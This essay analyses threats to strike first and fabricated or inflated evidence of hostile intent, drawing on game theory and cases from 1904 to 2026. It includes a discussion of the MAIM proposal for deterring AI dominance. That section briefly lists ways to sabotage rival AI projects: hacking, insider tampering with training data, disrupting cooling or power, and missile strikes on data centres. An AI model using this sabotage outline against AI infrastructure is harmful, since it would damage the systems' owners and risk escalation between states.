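A state that plans to strike first usually has a reason to keep quiet about it. In February 1904 the Japanese chief of staff estimated that Japan had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once. The Russians thought they would almost certainly win, and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan might have changed their minds by explaining how it meant to fight, but that would have spoiled the plan. A loud threat to strike first is therefore some evidence that the state making it would rather win a concession than attack.

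The threat also gives its target a reason to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) and again in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

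In the bargaining example, a bluff can provoke an attack when there is an advantage to striking first. The prize is still 100 and war still costs each side 20, but whoever strikes first now wins 65% of the time. Striking first is worth 65 − 20 = 45 to either side, so both still prefer an even split. Now suppose A again claims that war would cost it only 5. If B believes this, it expects A to attack unless A gets at least 65 − 5 = 60. That would leave B with at most 40, which is less than the 45 it can get by striking first. So B attacks, although A would have accepted half.

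Under an even split, B keeps 50 if A leaves it alone but expects only 15 if A strikes first. B does better to attack once it puts the chance of A's attack above one in seven. A's bluff may therefore provoke an attack instead of winning a concession, even if B thinks A is probably bluffing.

Fearon worked out the extreme case, in which the advantage of striking first is so large that no peaceful split is safe. In this example, that happens when the gap between the odds of winning when striking first and when striking second exceeds 40 percentage points, the sum of the two sides' costs. He doubted that leaders often think they are in that position, and noted that even in July 1914 they did not reason this way. He thought a first-strike advantage more often does harm by shrinking the range of workable deals, which leaves less room for error about the other side's resolve.

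Schelling asked whether each side's fear of attack could increase the other's, even between sensible governments. In his main example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. If both chances are below 50%, neither side chooses to attack, and worrying about the other's worries adds nothing to the danger. If either chance is above 50%, both attack at once, without fear building up by degrees. Robert Powell, another game theorist, later argued that rational adversaries never enter a spiral of mutual fear.

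Schelling found that two rivals' fears of attack can increase each other when their warning systems are imperfect. A government that fears an attack will set its system to react to weaker evidence, which means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. Its rival then has more reason to fear a mistaken attack and may adjust its own system the same way. Depending on the systems, these adjustments either die out or keep growing. A threat to strike first can start this process even if the state that made it was bluffing. Schelling also found cases in which a state does better by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, because its rival can then relax.

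The safety of such a threat depends a lot on how the target can respond. If B lets A know that it would attack A's data centres, A may slow down, but it may also strike B's missiles first. A target that cannot strike first, like the one the Soviet Union threatened in 1969, has fewer options.

### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), Mao meant to deter Soviet aggression, but Moscow saw the ambush as aggression. Soviet leaders responded by offering border talks, counter-attacking, and hinting in newspapers and broadcasts that they might use nuclear weapons. China had tested its first nuclear bomb less than five years before, and the CIA thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles.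 Even so, the hints made little impression on Chinese leaders. In April Premier Zhou Enlai told Mao that the Soviets were making "an empty show of strength".

Over the summer the threats became more specific. In June Soviet bombers moved to Mongolia and Siberia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the Xinjiang border. Five days later Boris Davydov, second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman of the State Department and asked him directly what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman answered that Washington would be concerned and would want to stay out of it. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, includes the American record of the lunch and identifies Davydov as a KGB officer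 under diplomatic cover. Moscow put similar questions to the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy.

American officials could not agree on what the question meant. Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon that Davydov was probably just curious, since a diplomat of his rank would not know what the Soviet leadership was planning. Rogers put the chance of a strike at "substantially less than fifty-fifty". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly", though he didn't conclude that they would attack. American intelligence had also seen the Soviet air force in the Far East stand down in late August, which can be a prelude to an attack. By the end of September Kissinger suspected that Moscow was using Washington by giving the impression that it had secretly consulted the Americans and that they did not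 mind. The French foreign minister told Nixon that the Soviets wanted to "scare China stiff" so that it would negotiate. The American military command in the Pacific could not settle the matter from troop movements. It thought the Soviet build-up might be a precaution or preparation for a pre-emptive strike, according to Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000).

On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking Eastern European governments about an attack on China's nuclear programme, but he left out that it had asked the Americans too. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with close KGB connections, wrote in the *London Evening News* that Soviet nuclear forces were aimed at China's nuclear facilities, and that the world would learn of an attack only afterwards. Moscow had publicly called talk of an attack "an absurd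 fabrication".

This time China's leaders took the threat seriously. Within a day of Helms's remarks they ordered people to dig shelters, planned the evacuation of cities and mobilised the border provinces. On 11 September Zhou met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport and warned him that China would treat a strike on its nuclear bases as the start of a war and fight to the end. The two governments then agreed to open formal talks on 20 October.

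The agreement did not calm China's leaders. Officials noticed in the minutes that Kosygin had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike. They expected an attack on 1 October, China's National Day, and when none came, they took that as a sign that one must be close. Some feared that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators would carry nuclear weapons. Mao left for Wuhan, other leaders scattered, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it is known to have done so.

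The Soviet Union did not attack, and the talks began on schedule. China had dropped its demand that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were unequal, and a CIA report in November concluded that Beijing had "flinched". The Soviet gain was modest. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) notes that the talks ended the nuclear crisis but took more than a decade to produce a settlement.

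Gerson found no evidence that Moscow ever seriously contemplated a nuclear strike. He thinks the questions to foreigners were mainly a way to push China into negotiating, though Soviet leaders may have given more thought to a conventional air raid. But the archives are incomplete, and Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister wanted to use huge nuclear weapons to get rid of the Chinese threat for good, and that another senior officer opposed him. Theatrum Belli's *Le conflit sino-soviétique de 1969*, a French account, argues that there was a real risk of limited nuclear strikes, but that Moscow held back because it saw no quick gain and could not sustain a war in the Far East without weakening its position in Europe. Neither Gerson nor the French account attributes Soviet restraint to an American threat.

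Chinese leaders dismissed Soviet hints of a strike when they heard them directly, but believed them when they came through other countries. Gerson suggests they assumed that Moscow would not discuss such a plan with foreigners unless it was serious, and that Washington would not publicise it unless American officials thought so too. If he is right about Soviet intentions, both assumptions were wrong. Moscow probably raised the plan because it wanted Beijing to hear of it, and the State Department thought a strike unlikely. It is hard to say how much the indirect route itself made the threat more believable, because the killing of 38 soldiers two weeks earlier had given China a new reason to be afraid.

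The Soviet threat against China is one of the better examples of a nuclear threat that won a concession, but it was riskier than Moscow seems to have expected. China had too few missiles to disarm the Soviet Union, so in its fear it dug shelters and dispersed its leaders. A target with a real chance of destroying Soviet forces on the ground would have had a reason to strike first.

### A nuclear alert that nobody explained

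American nuclear forces went on a secret alert in the same month, which the Pentagon called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that the State Department historians who edited the classified documents found no definitive explanation for it. One theory is that Nixon wanted Moscow to believe he was ready to use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, so that it would press Hanoi to make peace. The other is that he was warning Moscow not to attack China.

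Documents published by the National Security Archive lend some support to the Vietnam theory. In 1972 Kissinger told a Defense Department official that Nixon wanted opponents to worry that the Americans "might be 'crazy'" and might escalate far beyond what they had done so far. People now call this strategy the madman theory. Kissinger's remark is good evidence that Nixon believed in feigning recklessness, but weaker evidence that the alert of October 1969 was an example of it.

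If it was, the alert achieved very little. Hanoi did not give way, and historians have not been able to show that Soviet leaders knew what the alert was for. At best, officials in Moscow could see unusual movements of American forces. They had far less evidence than the American historians, who had the files and still could not settle the question.

Moscow's threats that year came with a repeated offer of border talks, so China knew how to make them stop. Washington never announced its alert or attached a stated demand to it. Because the alert was secret, Nixon also risked no embarrassment at home if he did nothing afterwards, so it did not commit him to act.

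Another weakness of feigned madness is that it makes it harder for the target to believe that giving in will prevent the attack. If the Soviets had believed that Nixon was reckless, they would have had less reason to trust him to stop once they had pressured Hanoi. A leader who wants concessions has to seem reckless enough to attack but reliable enough to keep a bargain, and it is difficult to convey both with bomber flights.

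### MAIM as forecast and as threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known threat to strike first in the AI race. The paper, written by three Americans, describes what any great power would do. It introduced MAIM, the idea of deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

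They argue that a state is in danger when its rival races towards superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. They consider waiting unacceptable for this reason, and sabotage fairly easy. Spies can get into most AI companies through a flaw in Slack or an iPhone, insiders can tamper with training data, and hackers can disrupt cooling systems or nearby power plants. If all that fails, a state could use hypersonic missiles, which no data centre above ground can currently withstand. A buried one would take three to five times as long to build, and other states could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else its owner values. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" between the AI powers, and that it needs no treaty, only governments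 that recognise the position they are in.

Fearon gives them some support, because his other main explanation for war fits this case well. Suppose A and B have even odds today, but A's AI will raise its chance of winning a war to 95% next year. By then B would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting (5 − 20 = −15), so A could take the whole 100. If B fights now, it can expect 30 (50 − 20). B would prefer a deal that left it with 40 permanently, and so might A, but nothing forces A to honour the deal once it is stronger. Neither side has misread the other, and B's threat to strike is sincere. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that this commitment problem, more than bluffing, creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before anyone builds superintelligence.

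But *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends the threat it predicts. It advises states to build up their means of attacking AI projects and to make each side's readiness to use them common knowledge. It also notes that the threat gives a state leverage to demand inspections of its rival's data centres. Its aims are fairly peaceful. The threat is meant to hold back a reckless race while the powers work out how to check on each other, and the paper proposes putting large data centres in remote places so that an attack would not hit a city.

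Critics doubt that the threat would be credible or safe. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that MAIM has little in common with the nuclear deterrence it is named after. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone could see, whereas under MAIM it would have to attack first, on uncertain evidence. It would have no assurance that the attack would stop the project, and there would be a real chance of starting a war between nuclear powers. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the idea could be fixed, but only if states set the trigger much earlier than the final push to superintelligence, while there was still time to react. Others doubt that states could see how close a rival was to superintelligence.

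Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They hold that the case for MAIM does not depend on it closely resembling nuclear deterrence, and that states have often deterred one another without agreeing exactly where the red lines are. They also think the alternatives are worse, which is hard to assess because it means comparing a risky policy with several others that nobody has tried.

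A threat can deter even if it probably won't be carried out. Suppose that A gets 60 if it finishes first, 40 if both sides slow down, and −20 if it races and B sabotages its project. If p is the chance of sabotage, racing gives A 60 − 80p on average, so A does better to slow down when p is above 25%, provided that B would slow down too.

A published statement's effect on p is harder to judge. If A's leaders already put p at 40%, they had reason to slow down before they read *Superintelligence Strategy*. If they put it at 5%, they need new evidence about B, but Hendrycks and colleagues offer an argument about incentives that anyone could have made without knowing Beijing's plans. A good argument can still change a reader's mind, for instance by showing how easy sabotage is. But the bare claim that states will sabotage one another has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because people who want MAIM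 to work have reason to make that claim whether or not it is true.

A useful forecast of sabotage would give a probability and examine why it might not happen, such as fear of a nuclear war, but a threat of sabotage works better if it sounds certain. When Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", a reader cannot tell how much of the confidence comes from evidence and how much from the wish to deter.

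Events may not show whether B meant its threat either. If nobody races for dominance and no sabotage follows, MAIM may have worked, or B may never have meant to attack. Covert sabotage would be hard to count even if it were common. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often turn out unpredictably, which gives a saboteur cover. That helps B slow A down unnoticed, but it undermines the threat, because A learns nothing about B's resolve from a failure it blames on bad luck. To deter A, B would have to let A know that it was responsible, and then A could repair the weakness and might retaliate.

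The prediction could also help make itself come true. If Chinese officials read that prominent Americans regard sabotage as normal between AI powers, they may decide they need the means to do it. They may also conclude that Washington is preparing to sabotage them. Neither reaction would show that Beijing had already been planning sabotage.

### Threats on someone else's behalf

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves rely on a second-hand claim. They argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional advisory commission had suggested, partly on the grounds that China "would not sit idle" while the United States built it. They may well be right, but they cite no Chinese plan or official. The claim is an American inference about China, used to persuade other Americans.

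In the invented case, too, A heard of B's threat from someone else, and people who want opposite things can use the same claim. Someone who wants A to pause can say that B will attack if A continues. Someone who wants a treaty can say that only a deal will prevent the attack. Someone who wants A to race can say that B's readiness to attack proves it is hostile, so A should put air defences around its data centres and finish as fast as it can. All three might sincerely believe the claim, but each would be tempted to repeat it on poor evidence, so A should not take their agreement as confirmation that it is true.

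Suppose an advocate whose case depends on B's hostility would pass on the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.75 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so A's estimate should rise from 5% to about 6%. Now suppose the source is instead an official who has spent years arguing that B is harmless and would be embarrassed to report otherwise. That official might pass on the claim with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.03 if it were false. The ratio is 10, so the estimate should rise to about 34%. A learns most from sources who had a reason not to pass on the claim, but it has to check that they really had one. An AI company might seem to hurt itself by admitting that its data centres are targets, but the admission helps the company if it is asking the government to pay for their protection.

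Second-hand threats also work poorly in bargaining. In the bargaining example above, B hands over 45 and gets peace in return, because the state that made the claim also accepts the offer. An advocate in A's capital cannot accept anything on B's behalf. If A slows down in response to the advocate, B has promised nothing in exchange and may not know that anyone made a threat in its name. B could take the concession and race ahead.

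Sometimes the rival is behind the rumour, as Moscow was in 1969. B's public denial does not rule that out, because Moscow also denied its threats. But Moscow wanted something that China could give, and it kept offering to discuss it. If B had planted the report to make A slow down, A would expect B's diplomats to have terms in mind if A asked privately what would satisfy B. A refusal to discuss terms would be mild evidence that the report came from someone else, or that B had already decided to attack and saw no use in talking.

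Citing the threat of a first strike to justify racing faster may make a strike more likely. If A expects an attack, air defences and buried data centres look sensible to it, but B may see them as preparations for a bid for dominance that nobody could interrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of such fortification could have this effect, and they want states to agree not to attempt it. If a false report of a planned attack leads A to fortify its data centres, B may start to consider such an attack, and would have reason to consider it soon, before the work is finished.

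## Fabricated and inflated evidence of hostile intent

The report that B will attack A's data centres could be false because B is bluffing, a third party such as the ally planted the story, an agency passed on only the intelligence that suited it, or an analyst made a mistake. A may be able to tell these apart because they benefit different people and leave different traces.

| Source of the falsehood | Who gains | Traces it may leave |
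|---|---|---|
| The rival bluffs | The rival, if its target gives way or is afraid to act | Loud claims with little physical evidence, and a refusal to let anyone check |
| A third party plants a report | Anyone who wants protection, or wants the two sides to fear each other | Several reports with one origin, and observers on the spot who find nothing |
| An agency selects true reports | Officials or politicians who want money or a change of policy | Contrary reports in the same files, and public statements firmer than private ones |
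| An analyst makes an honest mistake | Nobody at first, though others may exploit it | Stated doubts, and corrections when better evidence arrives |

Selective use of genuine evidence is especially hard to catch. Suppose A's intelligence service holds eight independent reports about B. Three have a likelihood ratio of 2, so each doubles the odds that B is planning an attack, and the other five have a ratio of 1/2. Together the eight have a ratio of 1/4, which lowers A's estimate of the probability that B is planning an attack from 5% to 1.3%. An official who wants money for air defences shows A's leaders only the first three. Their combined ratio is 8, which raises the estimate from 5% to 30%. Checking those three reports would not reveal the omission, because all three are genuine, so A's leaders would have to ask what other reports the service holds.

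### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellites. The missile was real, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, greatly exaggerated how many he had. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In December 1958 he told the American senator Hubert Humphrey that he had a new rocket with a range of 9,000 miles and nowhere to test it, and then circled Minneapolis on a map so that he would remember to spare it.

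Howard Stoertz, who worked on the American estimates of Soviet missiles, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that the United States could not search the whole Soviet Union until satellites became available in 1961. Analysts could not count the missiles, so their early estimates gave the earliest dates by which the Soviet Union could have an arbitrary number of them, such as 100 or 500. A worried reader could easily mistake these estimates of what the Soviet Union could do for forecasts of what it would do.

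The agencies later disagreed widely. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an internal memorandum, lists the numbers of Soviet ICBMs on launchers that they had forecast the year before:

| Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

By the summer of 1961 the official US estimate was that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 long-range missile launchers. A memorandum of 6 September, which the State Department has since published, called that "probably too high". Later that month a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut the figure to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four.

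Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had already given the Americans good evidence that they were wrong by supplying papers about Moscow's difficulties with its missiles. According to Weapons and Warfare, the papers did not change the estimates at once, because they contradicted what analysts expected and nobody was yet sure that Penkovsky was reliable. An internal CIA history (1975) concludes that spies, intercepted communications and photographs together closed the information gap in late 1961.

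By then the supposed "missile gap" had already influenced American politics. Democrats accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. As president he expanded the American missile force. Khrushchev's boasts won him some years of exaggerated respect, but they also gave the Americans a reason to build up a lead of their own. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba the next year partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

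The missile gap came from a Soviet bluff, American error and probably some self-interest. The Air Force, which stood to receive more missiles and bombers, made the highest forecast, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. But even the Army and Navy forecast was at least twice the September figure, so rivalry over budgets cannot explain the whole mistake. The CIA's public account, *What was the Missile Gap?*, calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The agency is judging its own work, but it cut its figures quickly once it had better evidence, as one would expect if the error was honest.

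### The warning to Egypt in May 1967

On 13 May 1967 Soviet officials warned Egypt that Israel had massed ten or more brigades near Syria and would attack within days. Officials in Moscow told Anwar Sadat, then the speaker of Egypt's parliament, and Soviet representatives in Cairo told the government. All of these warnings came from the Soviet Union, although they looked like separate confirmations. President Gamal Abdel Nasser had a defence pact with Syria, and on 14 May he began sending troops into the Sinai desert, towards Israel.

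The warning was false, and Egypt learned this almost immediately. General Mohamed Fawzi, the Egyptian chief of staff, flew to Damascus on 14 May and found no evidence of an Israeli build-up. On 19 May U Thant, the UN secretary-general, reported that UN observers had seen no concentrations of troops on either side of the line. The Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, had offered to take the Soviet ambassador to the border to see for himself, but the ambassador declined.

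By the time Fawzi returned, Nasser had publicly committed himself to defending Syria, and withdrawing would have looked humiliating. He may also have come to think that the crisis was working in his favour. He went ahead, telling the UN peacekeepers to leave Sinai and closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. On 5 June Israel attacked Egypt pre-emptively. The warning was not the only cause of the war, since Israel and Syria had been fighting along their border for months, but it started the mobilisation.

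Historians still disagree about why Moscow gave the warning. It may have invented the build-up to frighten Egypt into protecting Syria, a Soviet ally. Or, since Israeli leaders were openly threatening Syria that week, Soviet intelligence may have believed a bad report and passed it on without checking. The Soviet ambassador's refusal to visit the border is slight evidence of deliberate deception, but he might have refused in either case, because accepting would have helped Israel embarrass his government.

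A is in a worse position than Egypt was. Ten brigades are hard to hide on a short border, so one general could disprove the report in a day, but A can't check a decision by sending someone to look. Even so, being able to check did Egypt little good, because it moved its troops before doing so.

### When everyone knows what the provocateur wants

A person can also turn two countries against each other with only a public statement, even if both know what he wants and the statement requires no sacrifice from him. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012) adds such a person, an extremist, to their earlier model of an arms race. He might be a politician in country A who wants A to be hostile to country B.

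Some invented numbers show why they may not. A country gains 1 if it alone is hostile, and loses 6 if it stays peaceful while its rival is hostile. Being hostile also costs it a private amount, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If it thinks its rival will be hostile with probability p, it should be hostile when its own cost is below

1 × (1 − p) + 6p = 1 + 5p

With no extremist, both countries settle at a cost limit of 2, so each is hostile 20% of the time.

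The extremist now enters the model, and he knows A's cost. He wants A to be hostile but would rather B stayed peaceful, so he makes his statement only when it will make A turn hostile, which is when A's cost is between about 2.2 and 4. B hears the statement and infers that A is about to turn hostile, so B turns hostile too unless its own cost is above 6. This happens 60% of the time. A expects this, and the risk raises the highest cost at which A will turn hostile to 4. A responds to the statement only because B does, and each side's fear of the other is justified.

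Even the extremist's silence does some harm. If he says nothing, B learns that A is not one of the wavering countries, most of which would have stayed peaceful if nobody had provoked them. B's estimate that A will be hostile therefore rises from 20% to 26%. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. The overall effect in the example is as follows:

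| Outcome | No extremist | With the extremist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country is hostile | 64% | 46% |
| One is hostile | 32% | 38% |
| Both are hostile | 4% | 16% |

Both governments would be better off without the extremist, whatever their costs. In one equilibrium everyone ignores him, but A and B may not be able to reach it once each expects the other to react. An appeal for calm is unconvincing because, as in Aumann's game, a hostile government would make one too. A leader who does not respond may also look weak at home. If the model includes a large enough penalty for looking weak, ignoring the extremist is no longer an equilibrium.

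The extremist's statement works only if each side's hostility makes the other more hostile. If hostility instead makes the other side back down, he cannot influence anyone, but a known pacifist can. A pacifist's protest in A makes B bolder, and A then gives way. A provocateur can also fail if he misjudges his own government, because he may stir up B while A stays peaceful, which is the outcome he least wants. Adding a second provocateur in B can make peace more likely, because A can learn something about B from his silence.

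Baliga and Sjöström's examples include the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants whom Pakistan's intelligence service sponsored. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops to the Indian border from the Afghan border, where they had been pressuring extremists. This fits the model, though an attack does much more than send a message, and real extremists probably know less about their leaders than the extremist in the model does.

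A public accusation can still harm A after A discovers the ally's motives. If the ally announces that B will attack, A's leaders have to consider whether B now expects A to strike first, even if they do not believe the announcement.

### False secrets about nerve gas and germs

The United States spent years feeding the Soviet Union false information about American weapons. In 1959 the FBI arranged for an army sergeant, Joe Cassidy, to play volleyball on Thursday nights at a YMCA near the White House, where an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, also played. After some months the officer invited him to dinner. The journalist David Wise, who revealed the operation in his 2000 book *Cassidy's Run*, told C-SPAN that the Russians trusted Cassidy because they thought they had found him themselves. They would have been warier of someone who walked into their embassy.

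From 1962 to 1969 Cassidy worked at Edgewood Arsenal, where the army developed nerve gas. He gave the GRU genuine secret documents that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved. They included the formula for a nerve gas called GJ, which was extremely deadly but too unstable to put into a weapon. The Americans hoped Soviet chemists would waste years trying to make it usable. It is not clear that they did. Cassidy's case shows why a source's good record can be misleading, since his true reports were meant to make the false one believable.

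A similar operation on biological weapons may have done serious harm. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up its offensive biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) confirms that the country destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. American agencies were meanwhile using double agents, including the GRU officer Dmitri Polyakov, to mislead Moscow about American germ research. After Nixon's announcement they also claimed that the programme was continuing in secret. According to Leitenberg's slides for a talk at the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (2013), the operation ended after the FBI briefed a State Department group in mid-1971 and a member of the group alerted the National Security Council.

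The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* reports that Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. They signed the treaty banning such weapons a few months later and violated it for some twenty years. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff drew attention to the American deception in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), and historians have since argued about whether the deception contributed to the Soviet decision.

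The timing fits, and the false claim would have suited supporters of the Soviet programme. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake". They thought it might have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, according to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes their view that this belief may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

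But Leitenberg's slides also set out the case against. None of the available Politburo documents or accounts of the 1971 memorandum in which Soviet scientists proposed the new programme mentions the American claims, and none of the former Soviet insiders he had spoken to had heard of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most of the documents are still secret and a spy's report would have gone to a few senior officers who had good reason to hide its source. The insiders were mostly scientists and administrators, who probably wouldn't have known about such a report.

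The stronger reason for doubt is that the expansion had other causes. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) describes how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money and standing for genetic engineering, a field where Soviet science was far behind, and promoted it to the military as a source of new weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ programme, was arguing with colleagues who thought it useless. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told them that the Americans had lied and had moved their research into companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, would have supported his case, because it routinely exaggerated American threats. A 1970 article on "ethnic weapons" in an American army journal would have looked like further proof to Soviet officials, since in their own country it would have had official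 approval.

The deception therefore probably gave Smirnov and his allies a useful argument but did not create the programme. It also undermined an unusually strong reassurance. The United States gave up a whole class of weapons and invited Soviet ministers to the converted laboratories, while its own agents were telling Moscow that the disarmament was a sham. American diplomats who spoke sincerely about the disarmament may not have known about the deception. When a rival government sends contradictory signals, part of it may be deceiving the other side without telling the rest.

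### The missile-defence test of 1984

In 1983 and 1984 the US Army flew four tests of the Homing Overlay Experiment, in which an interceptor launched from the Pacific was meant to hit a missile launched from California. The first three interceptors missed. The fourth hit its target in June 1984, and supporters celebrated President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars".

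In August 1993 the New York Times quoted four former Reagan officials who alleged that the fourth test was a fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, they said the programme had rigged the test and faked other data to deceive Moscow, and that the false information also helped persuade Congress to fund the project. They claimed the deception led the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* warned that the accusers were anonymous and that officials who knew the tests well denied the charge.

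In July 1994, the General Accounting Office, which investigates government spending for Congress, confirmed in *Ballistic Missile Defense* that a deception plan had existed. The plan was to make near misses look like hits, so that the Soviet Union would overrate American missile defences and perhaps give more ground in arms control talks. It covered the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Defense Department dropped it before the third. In the fourth test, the interceptor found the target with its own infrared sensor and collided with it. There was no hidden beacon, and no explosive charge destroyed the target.

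The accusers were therefore right that there had been a plan to deceive, but wrong about the test they said was rigged. The department had made the target easier for the sensor to see, which GAO thought reasonable for an experiment, but it had not told Congress. It had also never told Congress about the deception plan, and some of the plan's equipment was still on the target after the plan had ended.

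The plan never produced a fake hit, so any fear the 1984 hit caused in Moscow came from a real success. Moscow may still have overestimated how much closer one hit in four attempts, under favorable conditions, brought a working shield. Deceiving a rival through a public test is also risky because legislators see the same result and may fund a weapon that does not work.

### Claims about Iran in 2025 and 2026

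Official claims about Iran's intentions are still in dispute. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that American agencies did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon. They also judged that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Gabbard added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. According to the IAEA, by mid-May Iran had about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly nine bombs if enriched further.

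Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within months. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told CNN a few days later that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. President Trump said that she was wrong, and she then said that Iran could assemble a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to. On 22 June American forces bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

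Gabbard's two statements are compatible, because the first was about what Iran had decided and the second about what it could do. Netanyahu's claim went beyond both, and he may have had intelligence that Israel has not published. Iran also had reason to keep its rivals uncertain. It had restricted inspectors for years, and an adviser to Khamenei had said that Iran might change its nuclear doctrine if its existence were threatened. This behavior could come from a state that wanted a bomb or from one that only wanted others to think it could build one quickly.

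When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the alleged threat included a planned Iranian attack as well as a nuclear bomb. Trump spoke of imminent threats, and senior officials told reporters there were signs Iran might strike American forces first. The next day Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had privately told congressional staff they had no intelligence of an Iranian plan to attack first. On 2 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Washington had known Israel was going to attack, had expected Iran to respond by hitting American forces, and had struck first to reduce casualties.

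Rubio was describing what Iran would do if someone attacked it, which is very different from a plan to start a war. The first public statements differed from the reported private briefing, so someone seems to have used the intelligence selectively or exaggerated it. But the account of the briefing rests on anonymous sources, and officials under pressure often describe a complicated judgement badly. Until the underlying intelligence becomes public, outsiders can't establish that anyone invented the claims, even though the claims were inconsistent.

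### Inflation and hindsight

Political scientists use the term "threat inflation" for presenting a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence warrants. An official can do this without saying anything false, by turning "could" into "will", leaving out doubts, or describing the worst case and letting the audience assume it is likely. Sincere people do this too. Intelligence analysts have reason to lean towards alarm because their agency faces an inquiry if it misses an attack, but usually just revises its estimate after a false alarm. AI companies and their critics also have incentives to exaggerate.

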